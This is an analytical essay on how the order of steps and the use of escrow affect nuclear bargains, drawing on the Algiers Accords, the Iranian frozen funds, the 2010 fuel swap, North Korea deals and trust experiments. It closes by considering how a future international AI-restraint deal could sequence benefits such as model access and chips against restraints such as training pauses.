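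In the invented deal, the provider would deposit benefits that cost it 60 with the third party. If the recipient took no steps toward restraint, the provider would get them back, having lost only their use in the meantime. If the recipient completed its restraint, at a cost of 50, it could collect the benefits, worth 100 to it, without relying on the provider's goodwill.

An escrow would still depend on the holder releasing the benefits and the certifier being honest. A recipient that gives up something worth 50 for a chance at benefits worth 100 comes out ahead on average only if that chance is better than even. The same calculation applies when the recipient goes first without an escrow and trusts the provider. Escrow therefore helps the recipient only if the holder and certifier are more reliable than the provider would have been. The provider, in turn, has to worry that the certifier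 will approve restraint that never happened.

### What an escrow needs

The deposit has to keep its value until compliance is verified. Gold and interest-bearing cash do this fairly well. Access to a frontier AI model would do it badly, because newer models could overtake it within months. A state can't deposit a promise not to attack, because only that state can honor it. A government can sign the legal texts for sanctions relief in advance, as the EU and the United States did in 2015, but no holder can stop it from reimposing the sanctions later.

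The trigger for releasing the benefits has to be something both sides can see and would find hard to dispute, such as a ship leaving port with 1,200 kilograms of uranium. A requirement that the recipient make "a complete and correct declaration" is a bad trigger because the parties can disagree about whether it has been met, as they did under the 2007 deal with North Korea.

Neither side should control the holder, either formally or in practice. A bank in a neutral country may still need access to dollars, which gives the United States leverage over it. A court can also seize the deposit to satisfy an old claim against the recipient.

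The parties also need a rule for who gets the deposit if the certifier cannot tell whether the trigger has happened. Whichever side gets it by default has a reason to prolong the argument. A provider that recovers its money at the deadline can dispute the evidence until then, and a recipient that can collect on demand has little need to perform.

### The Algiers Accords

The clearest example is the settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and the United States froze Iran's assets ten days later. By late 1980 Iran was still holding 52 Americans, and Algeria was mediating between the two governments. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and the agreements attached to it set out the exchange.

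The United States moved first, but it sent the assets to a third party rather than to Iran. On 20 January 1981, according to an award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), it transferred Iranian assets from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and overseas branches of American banks to an account at the Bank of England. The account was in the name of Algeria's central bank, so neither the United States nor Iran could draw on it. Once Algeria's central bank reported that the account held $7.955 billion, including about 1.6 million ounces of gold, Iran had to let the hostages go. Algeria would then certify that all 52 people on an agreed list had safely left Iran, and its central bank would instruct the Bank of England to pay. The hostages flew out on the day of the transfer.

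The deal also allowed either government to withdraw on 72 hours' notice until Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. The money would go back to the United States if Iran gave notice, but if the United States gave notice, Iran still had three days to free the hostages and collect it. Washington could therefore recover its leverage if Iran stalled, but it could not take the money back while Iran was releasing the hostages.

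Iran could immediately collect $2.87 billion, or 36%, of the $7.955 billion. Another $3.667 billion went to repay loans from groups of banks that included American ones, and $1.418 billion stayed in the account to cover other debts to American banks, some of them in dispute.

American companies and citizens had other claims against Iran, and many had gone to court to seize its assets. The United States agreed to end those lawsuits, and the two governments set up a tribunal in The Hague to decide the claims instead. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six chose the other three. The tribunal could also settle disputes about what the accords meant, which provided the rule for handling doubtful evidence.

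A second account made sure that Iran would pay what the tribunal awarded. Iran also had deposits in banks inside the United States, which Washington had several months to transfer. Half of each transfer went to Iran and half to this account, until it held $1 billion. Iran had to top up the account if paying claims brought the balance below $500 million. It would get back whatever remained once the tribunal's president certified that every award had been paid. The two governments chose the Dutch central bank to manage the bank holding this money, according to a Dutch treaty text (Overheid.nl, 1981). The Netherlands also granted Algeria's central bank immunity from Dutch courts in its role as escrow agent.

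The security account worked well while it had money in it. But the top-up was only a promise, because nobody held the money Iran would need for it. The balance later fell below the floor, and the United States complained to the tribunal (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 2021). The banking arrangements lasted, and the two governments used them fifteen years later to handle $70 million of a settlement (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996).

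Much of what Iran wanted was never in escrow. The United States promised that, after the hostages had left, it would lift its trade sanctions, drop its case at the International Court of Justice and help Iran pursue the wealth of the former Shah's family. For these benefits, and for its deposits in American banks inside the United States, Iran had to rely on US promises and on the tribunal.

The condition for releasing the escrow was also unusually easy to verify, because anyone could count the 52 hostages getting off an aeroplane and Iran could not secretly hold some back. Inspectors can count the centrifuges at a known site just as reliably, but they cannot be as sure that a country has no others.

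### Accounts that only look like escrow

The foreign accounts that hold Iran's oil revenue, which people often call escrow accounts, resemble escrow in that the money belongs to Iran and a third party holds it. But the United States has had far more control over them than Iran has.

From 2012, a foreign bank that dealt with Iran's central bank risked losing its access to the American financial system, unless its country was making significant cuts in its purchases of Iranian oil. From 6 February 2013, a further rule, section 504, required banks in those countries to keep what they owed Iran in a local account. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Sanctions Against Iran* described the effect as "locking up" the revenue. According to Treasury guidance in Iran Watch's *Questions Relating to the Implementation of Section 504* (2013), Iran could spend money from oil sold to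 India, for example, on Indian goods, or on food and medicine from anywhere, but could not withdraw it as cash or take it home.

The rules for these accounts specified how Iran could spend the money, but not what it had to do to get the money back, and Washington could change the rules without asking Iran. The 2013 interim deal set conditions for releasing $4.2 billion of such money, although the powers still controlled its release.

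The banks were supposedly independent, but they had a strong reason to refuse even permitted payments. Clayton Thomas of the Congressional Research Service told Congress that foreign banks had been unwilling to deal with Iranian banks, so the money accumulated (*Statement of Clayton Thomas*, 2023).

In September 2023 the United States let $6 billion in frozen Iranian funds move from South Korea to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange, in which Iran freed five Americans and the United States granted clemency to five Iranians. The money had to stay in restricted accounts and could pay only for food, medicine, medical devices and farm goods from approved sellers outside Iran. A State Department spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *U.S. allows release of frozen Iranian funds* (2023), said the United States would have oversight of "how and when these funds are used".

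Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the exchange. That day, a Treasury official said "not a penny" of the money had been spent. According to a press report that Thomas cites, American and Qatari officials then agreed to block its use for an unspecified time.

In a true escrow, the release of the prisoners would have ended Washington's control over the money. Here the United States kept that control after Iran had released them. It could say that it had openly reserved this control, and that paying for Iran's food would free other Iranian money for Hamas. But the prisoner exchange was complete, and Iran could not undo its part.

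Thomas points out that the United States might have been unable to confiscate the money, because it had no jurisdiction over accounts in Qatar. But it did not need to confiscate the money, because it could threaten sanctions against any bank that handled a payment. Qatar also had reason to cooperate, because it is an American ally and hosts major US bases. Iran's main means of retaliation was to stop using Qatar as a go-between, which would have hurt Iran too.

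| Arrangement | Who held the money | What released it | Who could block a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers escrow, 1981 | The Bank of England, for Algeria's central bank | Algeria's certificate that the hostages had left | Algeria, by refusing the certificate; the United States had no right to do so once the hostages were out |
| Oil accounts, from 2013 | Banks in the importing countries | A purchase that met American rules | The bank, or the United States by threatening the bank |
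| Qatar accounts, from 2023 | Banks in Qatar | A purchase of humanitarian goods, under American oversight | Qatar, its banks or the United States |

On 29 June 2026, President Pezeshkian said that Qatar would release the same $6 billion (Associated Press, *Iran's president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released*, 2026). He described it as part of a plan covering $12 billion, but American officials replied that Iran had received nothing so far (Subash, *Iran claims $6 Billion of frozen resources to be released from Qatar*, 2026). The next day Qatar said the money still came under the 2023 agreement and was for humanitarian goods (Sky News Arabia, *6 مليارات دولار.. قطر تكشف مصير أموال إيرانية مجمدة*). Qatar was therefore still following stricter terms than those of the June memorandum.

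### Uranium as the deposit

A third party can also hold what the recipient gives up. In 2009 Iran asked the IAEA for help getting fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that made medical isotopes. Amano (2010), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, recalls that his predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed in October that Iran ship out low-enriched uranium, which Russia would enrich further and France would turn into reactor fuel. France, Russia and the United States, which together with the IAEA became known as the Vienna Group, accepted the proposal.

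Crail writes in *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* that Iran would have exported 1,200 kilograms of uranium in one batch by the end of the year. That was roughly enough for one bomb if Iran enriched it further. Iran had about 1,600 kilograms at the time, so it would have been left with too little for a weapon. But it would then have waited about a year for the fuel, with most of its uranium in the hands of countries it distrusted.

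Iran asked for "100 percent guarantees" and suggested exchanging the uranium for the fuel simultaneously on its own soil, or in small batches. Neither idea gave the Vienna Group what it wanted. France needed about a year to make the fuel, so a simultaneous exchange would have left the uranium in Iran for that year. Small batches would have done little to reduce the stockpile, because Iran was producing up to about 100 kilograms a month and could have replaced each batch as it left.

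ElBaradei then proposed that Turkey hold the uranium in escrow until the fuel arrived. Iran would get its uranium back if the fuel never came, and in the meantime could not use it for a bomb. Turkey's energy minister said his country had "no problem" with storing the uranium, but Iran did not agree for another six months. In February 2010 Iran began enriching some of its uranium to 20%, saying it needed to fuel the reactor.

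On 17 May 2010 Brazil, Turkey and Iran announced that Iran would accept the escrow after all. Under their agreement, known as the Tehran Declaration (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs*, 2010), Iran would deposit 1,200 kilograms in Turkey within a month of a final agreement with the Vienna Group, which would deliver 120 kilograms of fuel within a year. President Obama had recommended this kind of escrow in a letter to Brazil's president four weeks earlier.

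### Why the Tehran Declaration failed

The Vienna Group replied on 9 June with nine objections, which MR Online's *A Lesson in Bad Faith*, a commentary sympathetic to Iran, reproduces from Reuters. Some were about the escrow. Under the declaration, Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request if the terms "are not respected". It did not specify who would judge this, so Iran could in effect have decided for itself whether the terms had been broken. Under ElBaradei's version, Iran could reclaim the uranium only if the fuel failed to arrive.

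The declaration also did not say what would happen to the uranium after Iran received the fuel. It had a rule for returning the uranium to Iran but none for releasing it to the other side. The Vienna Group also objected that the uranium would remain Iran's property, whereas the earlier plan had put it in the IAEA's custody. This mattered less, because a depositor can own something without having the right to take it back.

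Negotiators could probably have fixed these clauses. A harder problem was that the deposit had lost much of its value to the Vienna Group while Iran was deciding. By May 2010 Iran had about 2,400 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. If 1,200 went to Turkey, Iran would still have enough at home for one bomb. A year earlier, the same shipment would have left Iran without enough for a bomb for a while.

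Iran had also kept enriching to 20%. In February, the head of its atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, had said this would stop if other countries supplied the fuel. On the day of the declaration, he said enrichment had nothing to do with the swap and would continue. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran's New Dual Track* calls this the most important objection. The objection was strong because Iran would have been making material much closer to weapons grade after losing its stated reason for doing so.

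The timing was also bad, because the United States and its partners had spent months negotiating new sanctions and circulated the draft resolution the day after the declaration. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said Iran had agreed to the swap only because that draft was about to appear. The Security Council adopted the resolution on 9 June by twelve votes to two, with one abstention. Brazil and Turkey cast the two opposing votes, and both complained in the UN Security Council's *6335th meeting* (2010) that the Vienna Group's reply had arrived only hours before.

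Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said nobody had told the mediators that the 20% enrichment had to stop. American officials said they had raised it with Brazil. Obama's letter had asked for the escrow but, by the officials' own account, had not set out everything Washington wanted. The Vienna Group had good grounds for asking for changes, but Washington seems to have been unwilling to delay the sanctions while it negotiated the changes. Iran responded by refusing to hold talks until late August, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iranian Fuel Swap Still Up for Discussion*.

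Iran and Russia did not need an escrow for their December 2015 uranium exchange because Russia did not have to spend a year manufacturing what it owed.

### Assets that a cheat would lose

The economist Oliver Williamson studied a related device in *Credible Commitments* (1983), a paper on how firms protect their deals when they cannot rely on courts. He called it a hostage, meaning an asset that a party loses if it breaks its word. An escrow usually holds the thing being traded, which goes to the other side when the deal succeeds. A hostage is an additional asset that its owner keeps or gets back by honoring the deal.

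Suppose the provider in the invented deal delivers everything first. The recipient could then save 50 by doing nothing. But if it has posted an asset that it values at 55 and would forfeit by cheating, cheating would leave it 5 worse off, so even a purely selfish recipient would do its part.

The other side may invent a violation to keep the hostage. The best hostage is therefore worth a great deal to the party that gives it and nothing to the party that might claim it. Williamson's example is a king who must send away one of two daughters he loves equally as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

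By this standard, cash is a poor hostage unless a neutral party holds it and decides whether anyone has cheated. The 1981 security account met that condition. It held Iran's own money, and if Iran refused to pay an award, the claimant could collect from the account. Uranium stored in Turkey would have come closer to Williamson's ideal, because Iran valued it highly and Turkey had little use for it.

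The side providing benefits can also put up a deposit that it loses if it breaks the deal. When the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, it forfeited nothing that Iran could collect. If it had placed several billion dollars with a neutral bank, payable to Iran if the United States restored sanctions while inspectors were still reporting compliance, leaving would have cost it money and given Iran some compensation. Congress would probably have refused to fund such a deposit, and the sum might have been too small to change a president's mind.

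### After the release, and before it

An escrow can ensure that a benefit arrives, but it can't control what either side does afterwards. In the Algiers Accords, the United States pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. A bank could not hold that pledge in escrow, and the hostages were home before anyone could see whether the United States would keep it. Likewise, a recipient can collect payment for shutting down a reactor and restart it the next year.

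The parties can hold back part of the deposit to cover later conduct, as the security account covered later claims. For a freeze, the holder might release one tranche each year after inspectors confirm that the reactor has stayed shut. But the recipient has to do without the money until the holder releases it.

That delay is serious for a government that entered the deal because it was short of money. It cannot buy grain or pay salaries with money still held at a foreign bank, even if it is certain to receive that money in two years and interest preserves its value.

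The provider may also lose nothing by waiting. The frozen assets of 1981 and the $6 billion in Qatar both belonged to Iran, so the United States did not lose the use of its own money. It still had an urgent reason to complete the exchange in 1981, because its citizens were captive, but by October 2023 the Americans covered by the later deal were already home.

A small advance could help a recipient that cannot wait, while the rest of the money stays in escrow. The holder could also pay suppliers of food and medicine directly from the first day, which was roughly the plan in Qatar. A bank might lend against the deposit, but only if it were confident that no government could stop the holder from paying.

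## Does the evidence show that order decides whether a deal lasts?

States have made only a handful of nuclear bargains, and these differed in many ways besides the order of their steps. In a laboratory, economists can change the order and keep everything else the same.

### Starting small in the laboratory

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) studied 256 people, mostly students in Beijing, in groups of four. In each round, every player chose whether to pay a fixed stake into a common pot. If all four paid, each got back twice the stake. If anyone didn't pay, those who had paid lost their money.

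Eighteen groups of four players faced the full stake, usually 14 points, from the start. Another 18 played six rounds at 2 points and then jumped to the full stake, and 18 more climbed towards it by 2 points a round. Ten other groups tested whether having more money changed how people played. In the twelfth round, all four players contributed in 11 of the 18 groups that had climbed gradually, 6 of the 18 that had jumped and 3 of the 18 that had started at the full stake.

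About 70% of the groups playing for 2 points succeeded before the jump, and only a third succeeded right after it. The share of individuals who contributed fell by just 15 percentage points, but one holdout was enough to make a group fail, and groups that failed rarely recovered. A nuclear deal that begins with seals and fuel shipments and then goes straight to warheads makes a similar jump.

Ye and colleagues then reshuffled the players into new groups at the full stake. In the first round, 86% of those whose stakes had risen gradually paid, compared with 74% of the others. The difference disappeared in the next round, after many of the gradual group had paid and got nothing back. If governments behave similarly, trust built with one president may not survive a disappointing start with the next.

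However, the players in Beijing had no reason to cheat, because anyone who expected the other three to pay did best by paying too. In a step-by-step deal, a side that has just received a benefit can gain by doing nothing in return.

In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) had 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz play a game with that temptation. A sender decided whether to trust a receiver, who could then share the gains or keep most of the money. After each round there was a three-in-four chance of another. Some senders could choose low, medium or high trust, while others could choose only high trust or none.

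In the basic version, the option of starting small lowered joint gains. Pairs that could build up gradually achieved 33% of the possible joint gain, compared with 46% for pairs with an all-or-nothing choice. Most senders who could start with low trust did so, giving up gains while they tested partners who might have cooperated anyway. Receivers also tended to reward high trust more often in the all-or-nothing game. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may signal distrust and discourage people who would otherwise have been honest.

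The result reversed when three of every eight receivers were computers programmed always to cheat and trusting paid the sender less. In that version, pairs that could start small achieved 13% of the possible gain, compared with 1% for pairs that could not. In two intermediate versions, the option to start small made no clear difference to the joint gain.

Bargaining between governments over nuclear weapons is probably closest to the version with the cheating computers, which favours small steps. But even in that version, senders who could start small earned on average about what they would have earned by never trusting anyone. Starting small mainly helped them avoid the losses other senders suffered.

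A third experiment, *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007), tested Schelling's argument about dividing a gift into small parts. Each member of a three-person group received six chips to keep or contribute to a shared project, which needed twelve to be completed. Groups with one round to contribute gave 2.7 chips on average, while groups with four rounds gave 5.2. When completing the project also earned a bonus, the averages were 3.0 and 6.5. These four treatments involved 240 people in Pittsburgh.

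Duffy and colleagues checked whether the extra giving came from players testing each other's good faith, as Schelling had suggested. They had another 60 people play four rounds without learning what their partners had given until the end. These players gave 4.2 chips, not clearly different from the 5.2 given by groups who could watch each other. Players who could watch did respond to what they saw, giving something 34% of the time after a partner had given and 9% of the time after neither partner had. But much of the extra giving seems to have had another cause. Some people may give by mistake or on impulse, and four rounds offer four chances to do so. That explanation probably applies less to governments, which are unlikely to ship out uranium on impulse.

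Even with four rounds and a bonus, only 38 of 300 groups finished the project. That is a worse sign for disarmament than for a freeze, which is useful even if it ends early.

### Would governments behave like students?

Governments are probably more reluctant to begin with a large step than the students in Beijing were, because a state that gives up its main weapon could lose a war, while a student who paid the full stake and got nothing back lost about five US cents. This strengthens the case for small steps.

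Other differences between the experiment and deals between governments weaken the comparison. The Beijing students' rounds took minutes, and a computer reported each result, so nobody could argue about whether a partner had paid. Between governments, each extra step takes months and can start a dispute. The students also did not know what later stakes would be, while a government can read the whole schedule and worry about the last step from the start.

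The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that small steps can help distrustful partners begin. But they are weak evidence about whether a deal will last for years, because each player could keep a promise without anyone else's permission.

### When a government cannot deliver

A president who signs a deal still has to keep officials and legislators behind it. In *The Domestic Politics of Implementation*, Aoki (2018) examined four occasions when the United States did not fully cooperate under its two sets of nuclear agreements with North Korea. She asked whether the United States had delivered its inducements, and noted that other scholars, such as Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland in *Hard Target* (2017), had studied whether inducements worked on North Korea.

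Her evidence included official documents, memoirs and exchanges with 25 policymakers and experts. For each episode she compared three explanations: that Washington was only reacting to North Korea, that American institutions were pursuing their own interests, and that individual officials disagreed about whether to cooperate at all. Domestic politics played a part in all four episodes.

The clearest case came in January 1995. North Korea had frozen its reactors and was complying with the 1994 agreement, which called for both sides to reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months. But Republicans, who were generally sceptical of the agreement, had just won both houses of Congress. The Clinton administration eased only minor sanctions, enough to meet the agreement's minimum requirement. William Perry, the defense secretary at the time, told Aoki that the president had found working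 towards normal relations too politically damaging.

In the other three episodes, North Korea's conduct mattered too. Aoki argues that stopping the fuel oil shipments in 2002 made sense only as a punishment. John Bolton, then a State Department official, later wrote that the intelligence about enrichment was "the hammer I had been looking for" to shatter the agreement.

In the last two episodes, both in 2008, Washington demanded verification earlier than planned and then insisted on a written promise about sampling. Aoki finds that officials who wanted the deal to survive made these demands partly to satisfy colleagues who did not. American politics therefore helped cause the change in the order of steps, which in turn helped bring the deal down. A study that treated order as the cause and politics as background would miss that influence.

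Officials could trim sanctions relief and diplomatic steps to suit opinion at home more easily than they could change a promised oil shipment or reactor. A recipient might therefore do better to ask for goods early and in measured quantities, even if it would value full diplomatic relations more.

Aoki also describes a trade-off for the provider. American negotiators avoided a vote in Congress on the 1994 agreement, which made it easier to sign. Members of Congress later held up money for it, partly because they resented being bypassed.

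She deliberately picked episodes in which the United States pulled back, so they cannot show how often providers do this. They also cannot show whether North Korea would have disarmed if it had received everything on time. Few agreements have been as controversial in Washington as these, so domestic politics may do less damage to other agreements.

### Was it the order or something else?

If order were the main cause of success, deals that kept both sides' exposure small should have lasted longest. The three deals between the United States and Iran fit this fairly well. The 2013 deal, which paid Iran in instalments for a reversible freeze, held for two years until a larger deal replaced it. Under the 2015 deal, Iran made deep cuts to its nuclear programme in return for sanctions waivers, and the United States left 28 months after the relief began. The 2026 memorandum, which put oil relief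 first, lasted about a month.

The North Korean deals don't fit the idea that small, matched steps make a deal last. The steps in the 2007 deal were small and fairly well matched, but it kept Yongbyon shut for only 21 months. The 1994 agreement left its most valuable exchanges until last, yet it kept the plutonium plants frozen for eight years.

Perhaps North Korea never meant to disarm and would have cheated under any schedule. Its enrichment programme is good evidence for this. But Aoki notes that North Korea slowed or stopped the disablement work only when the providers were late or withheld something it had been promised. It may have been willing to trade away its plutonium programme while keeping enrichment as insurance. The providers could have learned more about its intentions by delivering everything on time, but they didn't. An intention to cheat also can't explain what happened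 in Ukraine or Libya, which did give up their programmes.

Changes of government explain some failures better than the order of steps does. The 2015 schedule did not force Donald Trump to leave the Iran deal, though its reliance on sanctions waivers made leaving easy. A new government that opposes a deal can take away only the benefits that its predecessor has not yet delivered or that can still be reversed.

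A single large payment needs one vote in the legislature, while ten years of fuel shipments may need ten. Each vote gives opponents another chance to cut the money or attach conditions, as Congress did with the 1994 agreement. Small steps limit what the provider can lose to a cheating recipient, but they may also increase the risk that the provider fails to deliver.

Ambiguous wording caused much of the damage in 2008 and 2026, and changing the order of the steps would not have made the wording clearer. A small first step can at least expose a misunderstanding before either side has given up much. Vague wording can also be useful. According to Aoki, it sometimes lets officials save an agreement by adopting the harshest reading of its terms, which satisfies critics at home without ending the deal.

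Outside conflicts are harder to plan for. Iran, for example, lost access to its money in Qatar because of the Hamas attack of October 2023. A shorter schedule leaves less time for such a shock but requires larger steps.

On this evidence, order mostly affects how much each party loses if one of them leaves. Whether a party wants to leave seems to depend more on its politics and aims. The two are connected, because a government that would lose a lot by leaving has a reason to resist its own hard-liners.

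### Why caution can look worse than it is

Negotiators choose cautious schedules when they expect to be cheated. Such deals often fail, but they might have failed more often without the caution. The invented figures below show how misleading a simple count of failures can be.

| Relationship before the deal | Small steps | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful | 27 of 90 deals last (30%) | 1 of 10 lasts (10%) |
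| Trusting | 9 of 10 last (90%) | 72 of 90 last (80%) |
| Both together | 36 of 100 last | 73 of 100 last |

Small steps help both kinds of partner here, yet deals with small steps last half as often as other deals, because distrustful partners, whose deals fail more often, use small steps far more. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning groups to the different schedules, which nobody can do with nuclear states.

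The bias can also favour early disarmament. Libya disarmed first, but its programme was small and far from producing a bomb. A government with little to give up is more willing to go first and more likely to finish disarming. Libya's success does not show that a state with a working arsenal would do the same.

Failed negotiations are another gap in the evidence. North Korea and the United States could not agree on the order of steps in Hanoi in 2019, so there was no deal to collapse later. A study of signed agreements would leave that meeting out and so understate the problems with requiring complete disarmament before any benefits.

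A better comparison would include every serious attempt at a bargain, even those that never produced a text. It would classify each schedule as the parties first wrote it, because their later quarrels affect the order they follow. It would also compare attempts in which the parties' hostility, the programme's progress and the strength of domestic opposition were similar before the talks began.

There may never be enough cases to separate the effect of order from the five rival explanations, which are bad intentions, a new government, a hostile legislature, unclear wording and an outside conflict. Each of these can be present or absent, which gives 32 possible combinations, but there have been fewer than ten deals with North Korea, Libya, Ukraine and Iran.

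Researchers can learn more from these cases by comparing separate exchanges within one deal or between the same governments. Ukraine waited about two years for Russia to promise payment for its tactical warheads, under an exchange that had no schedule. The later exchange of strategic warheads for fuel did have a schedule, and Ukraine waited only weeks for the first fuel. Comparing these two exchanges gives better evidence that order matters than comparing Ukraine with Iran, but the evidence is still imperfect because the United States was more closely involved in the second exchange and was helping to pay for it.

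Accidental delays would also be useful evidence, because they don't stem from distrust. Under the 2007 deal, for example, workers removed fuel rods from the reactor more slowly than planned, partly because of concern about their exposure to radiation. If partners often retaliated after such delays, that would suggest that falling behind schedule does harm in itself. The 2007 deal survived this delay, but a single case is weak evidence.

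### Years of restraint or permanent disarmament?

The verdict on a deal also depends on what counts as success. The table gives two measures for each deal, as of December 2026.

| Deal | Lasting result | Restraint gained |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | All warheads gone | 30 years since the last warheads left |
| Libya, 2003 | Nuclear programme dismantled | Nearly 23 years |
| North Korea, 1994 | Two large reactors never finished | 8 years without making plutonium |
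| Iran, 2013 and 2015 | Old Arak reactor core never put back | About 5½ years under most limits |
| North Korea, 2007 | Almost none | 21 months with Yongbyon shut |
| United States–Iran, 2026 | None | At most a month's standstill |

If only permanent disarmament counts as success, the deals with Ukraine and Libya succeeded and the rest failed. By that measure, the 1994 agreement with North Korea did no better than the 2007 deal, since the country kept its nuclear programme after both. If the deals are ranked by how many years restraint lasted, the 1994 agreement comes third, with more years than the two Iranian deals combined.

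The North Korean deal, the most criticised of these, might rank even higher if each year a deal lasted were weighted by what the recipient would otherwise have built. Libya's programme had barely begun, and Ukraine would have struggled to maintain its warheads, but North Korea's two unfinished reactors could have made up to 300 kilograms of plutonium a year. The North Korean deal may therefore have prevented more bombs than any of the others.

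The years count for less if the recipient spends them on another route to a bomb, as North Korea did with enrichment, or if it can quickly resume what it stopped. After the Hanoi summit failed, North Korea rebuilt its partly dismantled rocket-engine test stand in about a week. But a long pause can become permanent even if no one agreed to that. North Korea never resumed work on its two large reactors after the 1994 freeze ended.

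Which order looks best also depends on how success is measured. The schedules that Ukraine and Libya followed look best if only permanent disarmament counts, although both states had unusual reasons to finish disarming. The yearly trade of fuel for a freeze, which could continue for as long as both sides wanted it, looks better if the measure is how many years a deal lasts. A provider that needs time, perhaps to improve its defences or wait for a new government, could reasonably prefer the yearly trade, but a neighbour within range of the remaining weapons might not.

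## In what order could an AI bargain deliver benefits and restraint?

As of late 2026, governments have not yet offered benefits in return for restraint in AI, as they did in nuclear deals with North Korea and Iran, and no treaty appears to reward states for forgoing frontier AI. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that nine governments agreed in November to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. Such protection is nearly the opposite of offering a rival some of the technology in return for restraint.

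Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, the two countries would still have to settle who stops first and how soon either would notice cheating.

### What do the proposals say about order?

Researchers have written more about what to share than about when. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) list three kinds of benefit: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They suggest that states with leading AI companies could offer these on condition that recipients join safety agreements. They would start immediately with low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure and narrow applications for farming or health care, and leave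 more ambitious schemes to international talks. This orders the benefits but does not match any of them to a step of restraint.

Dennis and colleagues discuss the risk of default. A country that has planned around promised benefits may be more vulnerable if they stop than if it had never been promised any. They expect potential recipients to be sceptical, partly because rich countries often miss their aid targets. In 2023, only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, gave more aid than the UN's target of 0.7% of national income.

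Other proposals tie benefits to restraint more directly. In Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), a coalition of states would regulate AI at home, keep high-risk systems from spreading and share benefits with members to make up for the burden of regulation. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. A coalition of this kind could start the benefits on the day a country joins or after a year of good conduct, and that choice would largely decide which side is exposed if the other breaks the deal.

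A more detailed sequence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the creation of AI far smarter than humans until they know how to make it safe. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes six stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking AI chips. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential reports on their major systems, and countries would pool resources so that each could benefit from AI without a fully independent programme. They would negotiate limits on training in the third stage and put them into force in the fourth. The last two stages cover safety research and an eventual return to development.

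Some benefits would therefore arrive two stages before the binding restraint. This front-loading is mild, because a pool can exclude a member later. But the six stages do not specify what a country must do to draw on the pool, or what happens to its share if it then refuses the limits. Scher and colleagues present the sequence as a hypothetical path and do not recommend it.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes limiting the computing power used in training for five years while a new organisation draws up the conditions for raising the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A fixed end date brings back the last-step problem. Finke notes that developers who expect the limits to lapse could use the time before then to prepare a larger effort.

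### Which benefits can a provider take back?

In an AI bargain, a provider can measure out a valuable benefit by the hour and cut it off at once, which was seldom possible in nuclear deals. Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access to computing over the internet as needed. Other AI benefits are much harder to take back.

| Benefit | How the provider can divide it | What the provider can take back |
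|---|---|---|
| Metered access to a model over the internet | By the day, the user or the amount of text | All future use, within hours |
| Hosted computing (time on chips in the provider's data centres) | By the chip and the hour | All future use, within hours |
| Exported chips | By the shipment | Only shipments still to come, unless the chips have remote locks |
| Money or a share of revenue | By the instalment | Only what it has not yet paid |
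| Internet cables and training for engineers | By the project | Very little |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | By the model | Nothing, once the recipient has copied them |

Metered access is the closest match to the fuel oil that North Korea received for keeping its reactors shut, since each month's supply is useful in itself. Unlike oil, though, access can have lasting benefits, because the recipient keeps any software or research it produced with the model and might use the model's output to train its own system. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap and so gives a trailing state a reason to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

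This problem is worse with chips. Giving a country chips so that it stops training large models is a little like giving it centrifuges so that it stops enriching uranium. Remote locks would help, but Dennis and colleagues think such controls still need a lot of research. Hosted computing gives the recipient much of the same value while the provider keeps the hardware.

Model weights are a poor first benefit to deliver because nobody can recall them if a safety problem appears. They are also a poor last benefit, since a provider that has handed over its best model has little left to withhold. But if the provider handed over an older model, the recipient could run it on its own machines if it ever lost access to the newer ones. That would make the recipient less dependent without bringing it to the frontier.

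A recipient will also compare any offer with what it could get without a deal. Dennis and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models near the frontier. For a recipient with that option, access to a provider's model is worth only as much as its advantage over the free one.

### What could a recipient give up?

| Restraint | How others can check it | How readily the recipient can undo it |
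|---|---|---|
| Declaring its chips | Sales records, satellite images and visits | It cannot take back the information, though the list goes out of date |
| Admitting inspectors to data centres | The inspectors know whether they can get in | Within a day |
| Pausing large training runs | Monitoring of the chips at known sites | Within hours, though it cannot recover the lost time |
| Moving chips to a monitored site abroad | Counting them | Over months, if the host agrees |
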